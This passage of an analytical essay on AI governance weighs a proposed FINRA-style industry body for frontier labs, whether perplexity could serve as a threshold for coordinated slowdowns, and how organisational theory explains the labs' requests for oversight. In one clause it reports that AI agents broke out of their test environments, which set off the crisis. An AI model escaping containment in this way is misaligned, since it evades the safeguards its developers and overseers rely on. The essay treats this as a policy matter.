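A standards body that coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested, would have to decide when a model was capable enough that labs should slow down. An agreement among competitors to slow down would also face the antitrust risks that the September slowdown already faces.

The decision would be easier with a numerical scale. One candidate is perplexity, a long-established measure of how well a model predicts text, on which lower scores are better. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words that actually come next in a text. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

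A numerical limit would improve on most safety frameworks, which rarely specify what would make a company pause. Perplexity also takes little compute to calculate, and researchers can estimate it for humans as well as models.

But predicting text is only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable while its score on the measure barely changed.

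Older models show the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that text prediction improves steadily as models get larger. Even fairly small models from that period were better than people at guessing the next word, but nobody would have trusted them to run a company's servers.

### How well the theory fits

Fligstein and McAdam expect people to build governance units in a crisis, and the proposal for a FINRA-style authority followed one. Their term "exogenous shock" fits that crisis imperfectly, because the agents that broke out of their test environments were the labs' own products. The government's interventions in June fit the term better, because they came from outside the industry and threatened the labs' control over when they could sell a model. Bloomberg reported that the administration took up its plan after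 Silicon Valley leaders complained that these interventions were improvised. A standards body offered those leaders a more predictable process.

The idea for SAFA came from finance. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations facing uncertainty tend to copy forms that others already consider legitimate. FINRA was familiar to officials and sounded stricter than a trade association, but the labs have so far copied little beyond its private status. SAFA would have no statutory basis, no compulsory membership and no government regulator like the SEC overseeing it. People mainly want an AI body to review products before release, but FINRA, as Politico pointed out, has little to do with approving new investment products before they go on sale.

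The incumbents were perhaps less divided than they seemed. Meta is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, yet Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the regulator that his fellow members favoured. Five days after the first report about SAFA, Meta and Nvidia joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in signing Trump's accord on outside auditors, so they could evidently accept auditors they hired themselves. The companies disagreed about whether an outsider should be able to delay a release, and on that point Zuckerberg and Huang got what they wanted without having to join SAFA.

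The theory has more trouble explaining the companies that asked for oversight. Amodei called for a federal agency that could block his own company's models, and the three labs reportedly sought a federally supervised body before planning one without federal supervision. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and SAFA's first reviews would mostly fall on its founders. This weakens an entrenchment theorist's possible reply that large labs already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated review, while a start-up would struggle.

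A better answer is that the labs wanted oversight in general but objected to the government's interventions in June. They may have preferred a regulator whose procedures they could predict and help design. Such a regulator would still leave them with less control than they have now, since even a friendly one can change under a new president. Their requests are therefore real evidence against the simplest form of the theory, although the law they requested did not exist. Congress is now considering bills that would give a federal regulator the power to block dangerous models, so SAFA's founders will have to decide whether to support that power or offer SAFA as an alternative.
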